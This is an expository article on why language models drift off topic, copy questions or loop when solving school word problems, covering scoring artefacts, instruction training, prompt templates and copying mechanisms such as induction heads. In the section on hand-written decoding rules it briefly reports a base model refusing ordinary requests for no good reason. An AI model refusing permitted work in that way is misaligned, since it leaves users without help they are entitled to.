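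The same stop string can also delete an entire reply. If the model begins by copying "Question: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs", the software cuts everything from the first word onward. The table shows how four invented replies would fare with and without the stop string if the program always took the last number as the answer.

| Reply to the duck problem | Whole reply | Cut at "Question:" |
|---|---|---|
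| "9 × 2 = 18", then the marble exercise | 5, wrong | 18, right |
| The question copied once, then "9 × 2 = 18" | 18, right | Empty, wrong |
| The question copied three times, with no solution | 2, wrong | Empty, wrong |
| "The answer is 18" repeated up to the token limit | 18, right | 18, right |

The stop string rescues the first reply and ruins the second, although both contain a correct solution. For the third, it changes only the kind of failure on record. Without the stop string, the program takes the 2 from "$2" and files the copied question as a wrong number, where nobody can tell it from an arithmetic mistake. With it, the program files the reply as empty, and the evidence of copying is gone. The fourth reply counts as a success under both rules despite being a loop. (If the token limit fell between the digits of the last 18, the program would read 1 and mark it wrong.)

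A stop string also has to match what the model writes. A model that followed the format of the prompts from Długosz and colleagues would write "Q:" before a new exercise, and a program that searches for "Question:" would leave the exercise in the reply. A model might also introduce its exercise with "Problem 2" or with no heading at all. An evaluator can limit these errors by saving the whole reply before cutting it, then counting how often the cut changed the score.

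The phrase "The final answer is" helps somewhat because it marks the number the program should extract. But a model that runs on may copy the whole pattern of the prompt, writing a new exercise and its solution. The reply then contains the phrase twice, once with 18 and once with 17 for the marbles, and the score depends on which match the program takes. Taking the first match is safer when a model runs on, but riskier with a reasoning model that gives an answer, checks it and corrects it.

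Answer extraction can fail even when the output is not degenerate. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a solution to a problem about tulips that was correctly reasoned but left the products 6 × 8 and 3 × 6 uncalculated at the end. An automatic comparison with the reference answer marked it wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o recheck every solution that failed this comparison and removed those that were correct in substance. GPT-4o judged only the final step, so it would probably have missed a correct answer if the model had then started a new exercise.

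### Error categories in the GSM-Symbolic re-evaluation

Some studies sort failed replies into categories, which shows degenerate output better than an accuracy figure does. Długosz and colleagues sorted failed replies from all 20 of their models with the original GSM-Symbolic prompt, and from eight of them with two other prompts that asked for written solutions. Failed replies were entirely empty, contained only blank space and perhaps "Q:", contained no number, or gave a wrong number. They put wrong numbers in a separate category if the program had found them by taking the last number in the text.

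Wrong numbers made up the vast majority of errors with all three prompts. Judging by these categories, the models lost accuracy mostly because they failed to solve the problems. But the wrong-number category can also include degenerate output. If a model copied the duck problem and the program took the last number in the copy, the reply would count as a wrong answer of 2.

Such replies are most likely to fall in the category for last numbers. Długosz and colleagues put its size at 9% with the original prompt and at 4% and 5% with the other two. They don't state whether these are percentages of all replies or only of the wrong ones. The 20 models averaged about 50% accuracy on the 5,000 new variants, so they gave roughly 50,000 wrong replies out of 100,000. Nine per cent would be about 9,000 replies if it refers to all replies, but about 4,500 if it refers only to wrong ones. The drop from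 9% to 4% or 5% is also hard to interpret, because the first figure covers 20 models and the others only eight.

Whatever the denominator, these percentages are not rates of degenerate output, because they include other kinds of reply. Some models solved the problem incorrectly and left out the phrase "The final answer is". Others followed the format but put words after the phrase. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's reply to the conference problem was that the problem was faulty and the final answer unknown, so the program would have taken −1 from the line before. Mistral-7B-Instruct's reply about the toys would have yielded −80 in the same way, though both replies were on topic. Phi-2's car-hire reply, which Długosz and colleagues use to illustrate the category, breaks off in the middle of a number that begins with 201 quadrillion, and the last-number rule would take that number as Liam's bill in dollars.

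The category also leaves out replies that looped without using the phrase but ended on the correct number. The program counted these replies as right, so the table of errors doesn't include them.

Replies in the empty category are only slightly easier to interpret. A model that writes "Q:" would normally go on to write a question, so the software probably stopped the reply at that marker. If it did, the category mixes replies that would have copied the given problem with replies that would have invented a new one. Evaluators can't tell which is which, because the replies end before the question.

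The number of empty replies varied greatly with the prompt. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave unusually many with the two newer written prompts, especially the one that asked for lists of quantities. With the original prompt it solved 47.4% of the variants, nearly three times as many as with the better of the two newer ones. When the researchers asked for a short Python function instead, it scored 55.1%, so its many empty replies to other prompts don't mean it had lost its ability to do arithmetic.

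Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time, and failed at both. They also say the results might reflect how common each format was in the training text. The high score with Python fits that explanation, since code is common in training data. Phi-2 had the opposite pattern, leaving many questions unanswered, but only with the original prompt. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could have concluded that either model, or neither, was prone to empty replies, depending on the prompt.

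When an evaluation asks for code, a copied question can't be mistaken for a wrong number, because Python either runs the function or reports an error. Across the eight models, between 0.5% and 9.5% of replies to the variants failed to produce a usable number for reasons such as a syntax error or a missing return value. Most of these were probably programming mistakes, not degenerate output. The researchers had prepared ten error categories and found only two cases that fitted none of the specific ones. One was gemma-2b's loop, which they noticed because it caused an overflow error, the error Python reports when a number is too large to handle. A loop that stopped partway through a line of code would have been counted as a syntax error.

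### Categories in MWPES-300K

MWPES-300K, the dataset in the 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues, contains 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models. The problems come from GSM8K and three other collections, and each model wrote ten solutions per problem at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o describe what was wrong with each solution, turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a clustering program to sort similar descriptions into 39 groups. Earlier researchers usually chose their error categories in advance.

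One of the 39 groups is "Irrelevant Content", but none covers repetition, looping or copying the question. Among the smaller models, irrelevant content made up 4.35% of the error labels for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.27% for ChatGLM3-6B and 2.04% for Qwen2-7B. Nine of the 15 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, had no errors with this label.

These are shares of labels, and GPT-4o usually found several errors in one solution. The 15 models together received about 1.4 million labels, or between four and five per wrong solution. If Llama-3.1-8B had the same average and no solution received the irrelevant-content label twice, roughly a fifth of its wrong solutions would have contained irrelevant content. That is far more than the 1.31% found in the hand check of Llama-7b, but the two figures measure different things. The hand check was a search of all replies for text unrelated to the problem. In MWPES-300K,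 the label covers only wrong solutions, and about two thirds of the problems come from a collection of harder competition mathematics. GPT-4o may also have labeled unnecessary steps as irrelevant, along with changes of subject.

Nearly every count in the published tables is a whole multiple of about 13.93. For example, the three highest counts for irrelevant content, 5,558, 6,101 and 7,968, are 399, 438 and 572 times that number. This suggests that the researchers labelled about one error in 14 and scaled up the results. The tables also have many zeros and hardly any very small counts, so the researchers may have dropped rare labels. A zero is therefore better read as meaning that a type of error was rare than that it never occurred.

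There may be no group for repetition because these models seldom repeated themselves. However, they are a poor sample for studying repetition, because all have at least 6 billion parameters and most are chat models. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 also makes loops less likely than greedy decoding does.

The method could also have hidden repetition. GPT-4o received the problem, the correct answer and the wrong solution, and had to explain the error. If a solution restated the same fact forty times, GPT-4o might have reported a misunderstanding of the problem or a lack of logical reasoning, which both have their own groups. The clustering program then assigned every description to the nearest group, even if it fitted poorly. If only a few hundred descriptions mentioned repetition, the program could have put them in "Irrelevant Content" or another large group rather than in a group of their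 own.

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort solutions into nine fixed categories from earlier research, such as calculation errors, missing steps and hallucinations. None of the nine was for repetition or off-topic text, and GPT-4o chose the correct category only 36% of the time. Its accuracy was 83% with categories drawn from its own descriptions.

An evaluator could test for this gap directly. ReasonEval, which Sun and colleagues review, turned correct solutions into faulty ones by methods that included repeating a step. Giving GPT-4o solutions whose only fault is a repeated step would show whether it reports the repetition, and clustering its descriptions would show how common the fault has to be before it gets its own group.

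## Off-topic text and missing instruction training

A model that solves a problem and then writes a new exercise hasn't failed at arithmetic, so its off-topic text needs another explanation. The usual one is that the model lacks instruction training. The argument has four steps:

1. A base model continues a document with whatever usually follows text like it.
2. In textbooks and worksheets, another exercise usually follows an answer.
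3. Nothing in the model's training indicates that a user wants only one answer, because few documents end after a single answer.
4. After an answer, the model therefore gives a new exercise a higher probability than the stop token, and it runs on.

Suppose a model has learned from worksheets with 20 exercises each, and how much of the worksheet is left is not clear from a single question. Another exercise follows 19 of every 20 answers, so the model gives the stop token a probability of 5% after an answer. With greedy decoding it never stops, because another exercise is always more likely than stopping. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the model writes 19 unwanted exercises on average before it stops. In instruction training, the stop token follows every reply.

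If the argument is right, the extra text should resemble the training text, and there should be less of it when the stop token is made more probable. The prompt should matter too, because it affects what kind of document the model is continuing.

### The phi models

Microsoft's phi models are a good test case because their training text contained many exercises. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) introduced phi-1, a coding model trained partly on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li et al., 2023) introduced its 1.3-billion-parameter successor, phi-1.5, and added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic textbook-style text to the training data. Phi-1.5 had no instruction training, and the paper reports that it "typically does not stop properly" and sometimes continues in the style of its training data.

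In one example, the prompt was a request for a polite review complaining that a badly optimised video game burned the user's laptop. phi-1.5 wrote the review, then added "Exercise:" and a request for a rude review of the same game, followed by "Answer:" and the rude review. The user hadn't asked for a second review, but it would be a natural next exercise in a textbook on writing.

Microsoft describes the same fault in its model card for phi-2, the model that priced 46 hours of car hire. It says phi-2 "often produces irrelevant or extra text and responses following its first answer", and attributes this to training data that consisted primarily of textbooks. The card gives no rate or comparison to support that explanation, and it also lists filtered web pages among the training data.

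In *Irrelevant text generation while prompting*, a user named ad6398 asked phi-2 to explain photosynthesis and found irrelevant text after every explanation. This happened with both greedy decoding and random sampling from the most probable tokens, with a repetition penalty on in both cases. If the argument is right, such a penalty won't help, because a new exercise consists largely of new words. Another user pointed out that the prompt began with "Instruction" instead of "Instruct:", the correct label for phi-2, but ad6398 got similar results after fixing it. A third user found that phi-2 normally ended its replies when the prompt had the right labels, and only occasionally continued to the token limit. These reports are anecdotal, and they conflict on how much the labels help.

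Models trained mainly on web text can also fail to stop, but their extra text may be different. Li, Bubeck and colleagues gave three base models the start of a sentence about what an AI would do first after becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B each finished the sentence, added another and then kept repeating it. phi-1.5 wrote several paragraphs that read like a textbook, including a definition of "theory of mind". This is only one prompt, but it suggests that textbook-like training data explains the form of the extra text better than the failure to stop.

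The researchers also trained a version of phi-1.5 on web text and code without synthetic textbooks, which allows a direct test of whether textbooks cause the model to keep writing after it answers. If they do, this version should add fewer new exercises. The published comparison covers benchmark scores, which don't record how replies end.

### Three rules in place of instruction training

If a base model runs on only because the stop token is too improbable, raising that probability should make it behave more like an instruction-trained model. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tried this with Llama 2 7B. They left the model's parameters unchanged and adjusted its probabilities at each step with three rules written by hand. Each rule adds to or subtracts from a token's score, and the adjusted probability of token w is

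p(w) = p_base(w) × exp(r(w)) / Z

where p_base(w) is the base model's probability, r(w) is the sum of the rules' scores for that token, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As in the softmax formula, one extra point multiplies a token's relative probability by about 2.7.

- **Ending:** the stop token's score rises steadily with the length of the reply, by 15 for every 250 tokens.
- **Fixed changes:** 15 tokens get the same adjustment at every step. The rule makes "I" and "should" much less likely, for example, because the base model used such words to refuse requests for no good reason. It makes some formatting marks slightly more likely.
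- **Repetition:** every token that the reply already contains loses 1.5 points, which makes it about 4.5 times less probable relative to unused tokens.

The ending rule is crude because it takes no account of the text's content, but the worksheet example shows why it can work. After an answer, the next exercise was 19 times as probable as the stop token. The rule multiplies the stop token's relative probability by exp(0.06 × L) after L tokens, which passes 19 at about 50 tokens. From then on, greedy decoding ends the reply at the first finished answer. In the middle of a sentence, the stop token might start out a million times less probable than the next word, and the rule would need about 230 tokens to overcome that. Replies therefore tend to end at natural breaks.

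Hewitt and colleagues measured the effect with AlpacaEval, a set of general requests for which a language model picks the better of two replies. The competing replies came from an instruction-trained version of the same Llama 2 model, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.4 |
| With all three rules | 24.4 |
| Without the ending rule | 10.4 |
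| Without the repetition rule | 14.3 |
| Without the fixed changes | 16.3 |

Removing the ending rule lowered the win rate most, as expected from the argument. But even without that rule, the model won more often than the base model, so failing to stop was only part of the base model's problem. Removing the repetition rule also lowered the win rate, which suggests that loops were another part. Hewitt and colleagues tuned the rules by hand on 56 other requests, and the test didn't consist of word problems. The win rate also reflects all kinds of faults, so it doesn't measure how much off-topic text each rule removed.

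Two of their other experiments suggest that the base model could already match answers to requests. In one, the base model gave a request's own reply a higher probability than a good reply to some other request in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the instruction-trained model did (77.4%). In the other, they trained the base model on 1,030 replies without the requests, and it won 43.3% of comparisons with the model trained on both. The replies alone could teach the model what a reply looks like and where it ends, but not which answer belongs to which request.

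Training on one narrow task also helped the models answer the general requests. After training on 1,000 GSM8K problems with solutions, Llama 2 7B won 23.7% of comparisons on these requests. The win rate of OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its original training, rose from 4.7% to 30.3%.

The exception was a Llama 2 model that Hewitt and colleagues trained on 1,000 records of chess games, in which the prompt gave the players' ratings and the reply listed the moves. The model won only 2.1% of comparisons, and almost all its replies were chess games. When asked how US states got their names, it began with "1. e4 e5". Each chess record had an ending, as did the GSM8K solutions, so learning to stop isn't enough to keep a model on topic. Here the extra training itself caused the model to write off-topic text in place of an answer.

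### How many examples it takes

If instruction training mainly changes the form of a reply, a few examples should fix most errors of form, while errors in reasoning should take more. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on word problems. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 100, 1,000 or all of the GSM8K training problems, and had GPT-4o check every wrong test solution for errors in format, reasoning and calculation. A solution could have more than one kind of error.

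Format errors fell sharply with 100 examples and then levelled off. Since 100 was the smallest number tested, fewer might have been enough. Reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed the same pattern.

Format errors are only a rough guide to degenerate output. The required format was unusual because the model had to write a smaller question before each step, answer it, and put the final number after four hash marks. A base model that worked through the duck problem in plain sentences but made a subtraction error would also have had a format error. Part of the early drop in format errors therefore came from learning this layout. But copied questions and unrelated paragraphs would also have broken the format, so they can't have been common once format errors had fallen.

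Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two ways of training Llama 3 8B on about 1,000 examples. The model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after training on general chat-style replies and 46.5% after training on GSM8K solutions. When GPT-4o judged the same replies by general quality, it chose the chat-trained model's replies 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24%.

A judge of this kind may reward a reply that looks helpful even if its answer is wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues' win rates are better evidence that the three rules produced well-formed replies than that they produced correct ones. Missing instruction training can explain why a model rambles after 9 × 2 = 18, but not every wrong answer, since a model that has learned to answer and stop may still be unable to solve most of the problems.

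### Prompt templates

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without training. A chat template is fixed text around a question that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. It makes the prompt resemble a conversation transcript, in which an answer is likely to come next.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, with and without templates. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply tried to answer the question, correctly or not. One of the templates, the R1 template, introduces a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers. Llama 3.1 8B and both DeepSeek models attempted answers more often with this template than without one. The three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, attempted answers most often without a template, when they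 did so for every problem.

DeepSeek-V3-Base answered questions least often without a template, although at 685 billion parameters it was by far the largest model in the test. Large models can therefore also continue a question instead of answering it, and may do so if little in their training text leads them to treat a bare question as a request.

Under the judge's instructions, a reply counted as an attempt if it engaged with the question at all, so a model that answered and then added three new exercises would probably have passed. The Qwen2.5 models' perfect score means that they started to answer every time, but they may still have kept generating text after answering.

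The wrong template can also greatly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math models, base models trained heavily on mathematics, with different prompts, using greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the average across five problem sets, including MATH500.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, average |
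|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 7B model solved 69% of the MATH500 problems when it received only the question, but none with the R1 template. It had the same parameters in both cases, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain the zero. The scores don't show whether the model failed to give answers or gave them in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

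In *Issues faced in reproducing the paper's experiments*, a user named Chensmile reported severe repetition from Huginn and a GSM8K score well below the published one. Huginn is a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before choosing each token. A member of the laboratory that built it asked whether Chensmile had applied the chat template. Chensmile had not, and concluded that plain text completion had caused the repetition.

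Huginn's original training included instruction data, according to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). If Chensmile's diagnosis is right, the fault came from a mismatch between the prompt and the format in which Huginn had learned to answer. But the evidence is thin, because Chensmile planned to rerun the test and posted no result.

The developers measured a milder effect of the prompt. Given eight solved examples, Huginn solved 42.1% of GSM8K problems with a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) and 34.6% without one. These scores include correct answers that weren't in the requested form. Counting only answers in that form, Huginn scored 34.8% with the prompt and 32.6% without it. Most of the gain therefore came from correct answers that a strict scoring program would have missed. The comparison doesn't test the chat template itself,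 so it can't confirm what caused the repetition.

### Base models that answer unprompted

The Qwen2.5 results count against the simplest version of the argument, because these base models answered bare questions every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba, which developed the models, trained them on questions joined directly to their answers. Alibaba did use question-and-answer data from its chat models in the original training of Qwen2.5-Math, but Liu and colleagues are guessing about how it arranged that data.

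Liu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on joined questions and answers to see whether it would respond better to later reinforcement learning, which it did. Before the reinforcement learning, however, it averaged only 0.14% on the five collections, compared with 6.0% for the version trained on mathematical text alone. If they measured the 0.14% with the R1 template, which they used in the later training, it resembles the collapse of the 7B Qwen model. A score on bare questions would test their guess better, because the Qwen models did well on those.

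These models change the argument's third step without refuting it. How a model responds to a question depends on whether its training text contained questions followed by answers and then an ending, whatever the developer calls that stage of training. Huginn and Qwen2.5-Math were both trained on question-and-answer data before any separate instruction training, so the label "base" no longer reliably predicts how a model will respond.

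Such data can also help a model answer without teaching it to stop. phi-1.5 correctly solved a problem in which Alice has 3 apples, receives 7, gives away 5 and then receives three times as many as she has left, for a total of 20. Li, Bubeck and colleagues tentatively credit the "exercises and answers" in the synthetic textbooks for its ability to follow simple requests. The same exercises may have taught phi-1.5 to add the rude review. Textbook exercises alternate questions and answers, so a model trained on them can learn both to answer a question and to continue with another one.

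### Drift before an answer

The argument explains off-topic text after an answer better than off-topic text before one. Once a solution is complete, a new exercise could plausibly come next. But even in a worksheet, the answer comes after "Answer:", so a base model should at least start to solve the problem.

A bare question is more ambiguous, because many textbooks list exercises without solutions or print the solutions at the back. A model given only the duck problem may therefore write another problem, as if continuing such a list. This would explain some of the replies in Liu and colleagues' test that didn't attempt an answer, and why results improved when a template marked where the answer should go. It doesn't explain why GPT-Neo copied the duck problem even though the prompt ended with "Answer: Let's think step by step." (discussed in the next section, "Repeating the question").

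The remaining cases may occur because small models have trouble starting a solution. In *First-Step Advantage*, Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the first step of each GSM8K solution, up to and including the first equation. Six smaller models then continued the solution with greedy decoding. For the duck problem, the first step might be "Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs a day."

The weaker models improved most. OLMo 7B rose from 13.6% to 37.9%, Llama 2 7B from 10.5% to 23.3%, and Gemma 2B from 7.5% to 17.8%. Phi-3 Mini, which already solved 77.0% of the problems, gained only about three points. When the weaker Llama 2 70B supplied the first step instead, Phi-3 Mini's score fell slightly.

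Some of the gain comes from the model having less to do. In the shortest GSM8K problems, the first step given to the model is half of the solution. Jain and colleagues found the final answer in only one of the 1,000 first steps they checked, but a step can make a problem much easier without revealing the answer.

Other evidence suggests that the start of a solution itself matters. With a single solution per problem, Mistral 7B scored nearly 50 points below GPT-4. When the researchers drew 35 solutions per problem and checked whether any was correct, it came within 10 points. Mistral could often produce a correct solution, but not reliably on the first attempt. The researchers also changed the solved examples in the prompt so that models would begin by asking themselves a question about the problem. This raised OLMo 7B's score from 13.6% to 19.4% without help from a larger model. OLMo 1B's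 score barely changed, from 3% to 3.5%.

Most of the bad starts that Jain and colleagues describe are ordinary mistakes. In one problem, half a dozen plates cost $6,000 each. The model multiplied $6,000 by 0.5 instead of by 6, although it later used the fact that a dozen is twelve. That reply passes the relevance test, and so do the paper's examples of unnecessary calculations and misread conditions. The study therefore shows that small models often make mistakes at the start, but it isn't evidence that they often go off topic there.

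It may still help explain how drift continues. A reply that opens with the health benefits of eggs makes another sentence about health more likely, just as a supplied equation makes more arithmetic likely. Some of the weakest models' gains might come from replies that otherwise wouldn't have reached a calculation, but accuracy scores can't separate these from corrected mistakes. Missing instruction training can't be the whole reason for bad starts, since four of the six models had received it. Such training also doesn't prevent loops in reasoning models, as described in "Whether small size, short training or hard problems are to blame".

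## Repeating the question

The worksheet argument in the last section doesn't explain why GPT-Neo repeatedly copied the duck problem. A full explanation has to cover both why a model starts copying and why it continues after the first copy. Researchers have much better evidence about why it continues.

A model can start repeating the question while writing what looks like an ordinary solution. Many good solutions begin by restating a fact, such as "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", which is also how the question opens. The model can then go on to a subtraction, which requires arithmetic, or to the question's next words, which are already in the prompt.

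Each copied token then makes further copying more likely, because a match with earlier text is evidence that the document is repeating itself. Suppose one passage in 5,000 repeats the passage before it, and the next token matches the earlier text 99% of the time in a repeating passage and 10% of the time, by chance, in any other. By Bayes' rule, each match multiplies the odds of a repeating passage by 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9, so after k matches the odds are 9.9ᵏ to 4,999.

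| Matching tokens so far | Probability that the passage is repeating | Probability that the next token matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 66% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 99% |

The match rates are invented, and a real model doesn't explicitly do this calculation. But a model trained to predict human writing should behave roughly like this, because this gives good predictions when a person has written the same thing twice. The predictions go wrong when the model itself wrote the copied tokens, because it treats them just like the user's words even though they are not evidence about the document.

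After the model copies the question for the first time, its input also contains an example of the question followed by a copy of itself. Each further copy adds another example.

### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how the probability of a sentence changes as it repeats. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They repeated each test sequence 100 times in a row, fed the text to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. The test sequences were 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

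In all three collections, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the first repetition than in the original sentence. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it reached a ceiling. The share of tokens that were both more probable than in the original sentence and ranked first, so that greedy decoding would choose them, rose in the same way. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect.

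Repeating a sentence can make it more probable even when it is nonsense. In a random string that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", the probability of "rounds" rose almost steadily with each copy. But the probability of sentences that were more likely to begin with rose faster and reached a higher maximum. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token at each step, so it tends to produce the sentences that repeat most readily. School word problems use common words in short sentences, so they may also repeat readily.

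Only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before, which is the one in 5,000 used in the table above. A model trained on such text can still get stuck repeating sentences because, as the table suggests, about six matching tokens are enough to outweigh the rarity of repetition.

When the software samples tokens at random, it may not copy the whole question even if each copied token is highly probable. For a 60-token question, if each copied token has a probability of 90%, sampling completes the copy only 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.2% of the time. At 99% per token the figure is 55%, and at 99.9% it is 94%. Greedy decoding completes the copy in all three cases because it always picks the most probable token. The results Xu and colleagues report for their model's continuations fit this difference. With greedy decoding, 44% of four-grams were duplicates, compared with 1.6% when the software sampled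 from the 50 most probable tokens and 1.1% in human text.

Self-reinforcement also has limits. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examine why models asked to repeat a single word often fail and write unrelated text instead. They link this failure to attention sinks, a normal feature of language models in which the first token of a text receives a disproportionate share of attention. A one-word loop can therefore turn into off-topic text, but a copied question contains dozens of different tokens and may not break down in the same way.

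### Induction heads

The models discussed here are transformers, which contain many small components called attention heads. Each head selects earlier tokens and passes information from them to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes a type of head that copies, called an induction head. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A occurs again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. The paper writes this pattern as [A][B] ... [A] → [B].

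Suppose a model is copying the duck problem and has just written "lay". A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the "16" in the prompt is marked as following "lay". The induction head attends to that position and raises the score of "16" as the next token. Once the model has written "16", the same process leads to "eggs". The induction head depends on the output of the earlier head, which is why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two layers but not in models with one.

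This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it would work on Xu and colleagues' random strings as well as on real sentences. It could also contribute to self-reinforcement, because each copy gives the head another place where "16" followed "lay".

Removing induction heads to prevent copying would also impair abilities the model needs. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled a small number of these heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. A model needs the same pattern-matching ability to follow the "Question: ... Answer: ..." format of a few-shot prompt and to carry the number 16 from the question into a subtraction.

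### The "toxicity" experiment

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes endless repetition to induction heads. It proposes that these heads come to dominate the model's output during repetition, leaving the other heads little influence.

Wang and colleagues asked five instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually wrote too many copies, and the excess grew sharply as the requested number rose. Common words and numbers tended to cause runaway repetition, but the models often stopped early on rare tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that poor counting can't be the cause, since a model that merely miscounted should fall short as often as it overshoots. This argument isn't conclusive, because a model could miscount consistently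 in one direction.

To find the induction heads, they gave a model a random sequence with a pattern to copy and recorded the score of the correct next token. They then damaged the pattern by replacing one token, and restored the original output of one head at a time. A head's importance is the share of the lost score that it brings back:

importance = (restored score − damaged score) / (intact score − damaged score)

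If damage lowers the score from 10 to 2 and restoring one head raises it to 6, that head's importance is 4/8 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these heads' share of the total importance rose sharply while the model repeated a token and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions.

This rise could be an effect of repetition rather than its cause, so the researchers also changed the induction heads, dividing each one's output by log(t + 2), where t is the generation step. With natural logarithms, the divisor is about 2.5 at the 10th token and 6.2 at the 500th, so the heads gradually lose influence. The table shows how many copies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote when asked for 512.

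| Change to the induction heads | Copies written |
|---|---|
| None | Uncontrolled repetition |
| Output halved throughout | Ran past the length limit |
| Output divided by t | 186.7 |
| Output divided by log(t + 2) | 118.9 |

Weakening the heads over time ended the runaway repetition, which is good evidence that they help to sustain it. According to the paper's text, the model then followed requested counts accurately up to 512, but 118.9 copies is less than a quarter of 512. The reply apparently went from far too long to far too short. Dividing by t weakens the heads much more than dividing by the logarithm does (by a factor of 100 instead of 4.6 at the 100th token), yet it left more copies, so the strength of the heads can't be the only thing that determines when repetition stops.

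Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument adds little to this evidence. They derive a collapse in the variety of likely next tokens by assuming that all tokens in the vocabulary start out about equally likely, which is not true in the middle of a sentence. Their experiment is also quite different from solving word problems. The models were instructed to repeat, so the experiment can't show why a model would copy a question that it should answer.

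### Repetition neurons and features

In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui searched for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, that become more active once a text starts to repeat. When they artificially activated these neurons from the 51st token of a text, the model repeated itself more than when they activated randomly chosen neurons. Activating random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

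According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), repetition neurons in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those in the top layers push the model to copy it. These neurons overlap only partly with induction heads. In Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, induction heads were most common in layer 14 and repetition neurons in layer 18. This order would make sense if the heads found the text to copy and the neurons then acted on it. But in Pythia and LLaMA models, Hiraoka and Inui saw no strong alignment between the two.

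Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, studied features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features at a time. To find the important layers, they first gave the models prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

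Yao and colleagues then amplified features in those layers one by one and scored the resulting text for repetition. They labelled a feature a repetition feature if its text scored above a threshold, so it is unsurprising that amplifying these features causes repetition. Their finding that switching the features off reduced repetition is more informative, and they report no harm to the models' general performance.

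More than one mechanism may cause repetition. Mahaut and Franzon, in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), distinguish two that run in parallel. According to the survey, one is a specialised copying circuit of attention heads and other components, which forms late in training and predicts with high confidence. If they are right, disabling induction heads would not stop all repetition.

### The training objective

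These circuits explain how a model copies, but not why training makes it copy too much. Welleck and colleagues blame the training objective. In standard training, the model learns to raise the probability of each actual next token in human text. They object that this adjusts the probabilities of all tokens, although greedy decoding uses only the top one, and that it never tests the model on a whole passage of its own writing.

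For their main measurement, they gave the model human text and compared its top prediction for each next token with the token the writer had used. The model's prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the writer's token. The model therefore tended to repeat words more than human writers did, even before it had written anything itself.

Part of the difference between 62% and 49% probably comes from always taking the model's top token, which can produce a gap even when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose that, at some point in a text, writers reuse an earlier word 40% of the time and choose each of 20 new words 3% of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities would rank the earlier word first, so its top prediction would be a repeat 100% of the time, compared with 40% for the writers.

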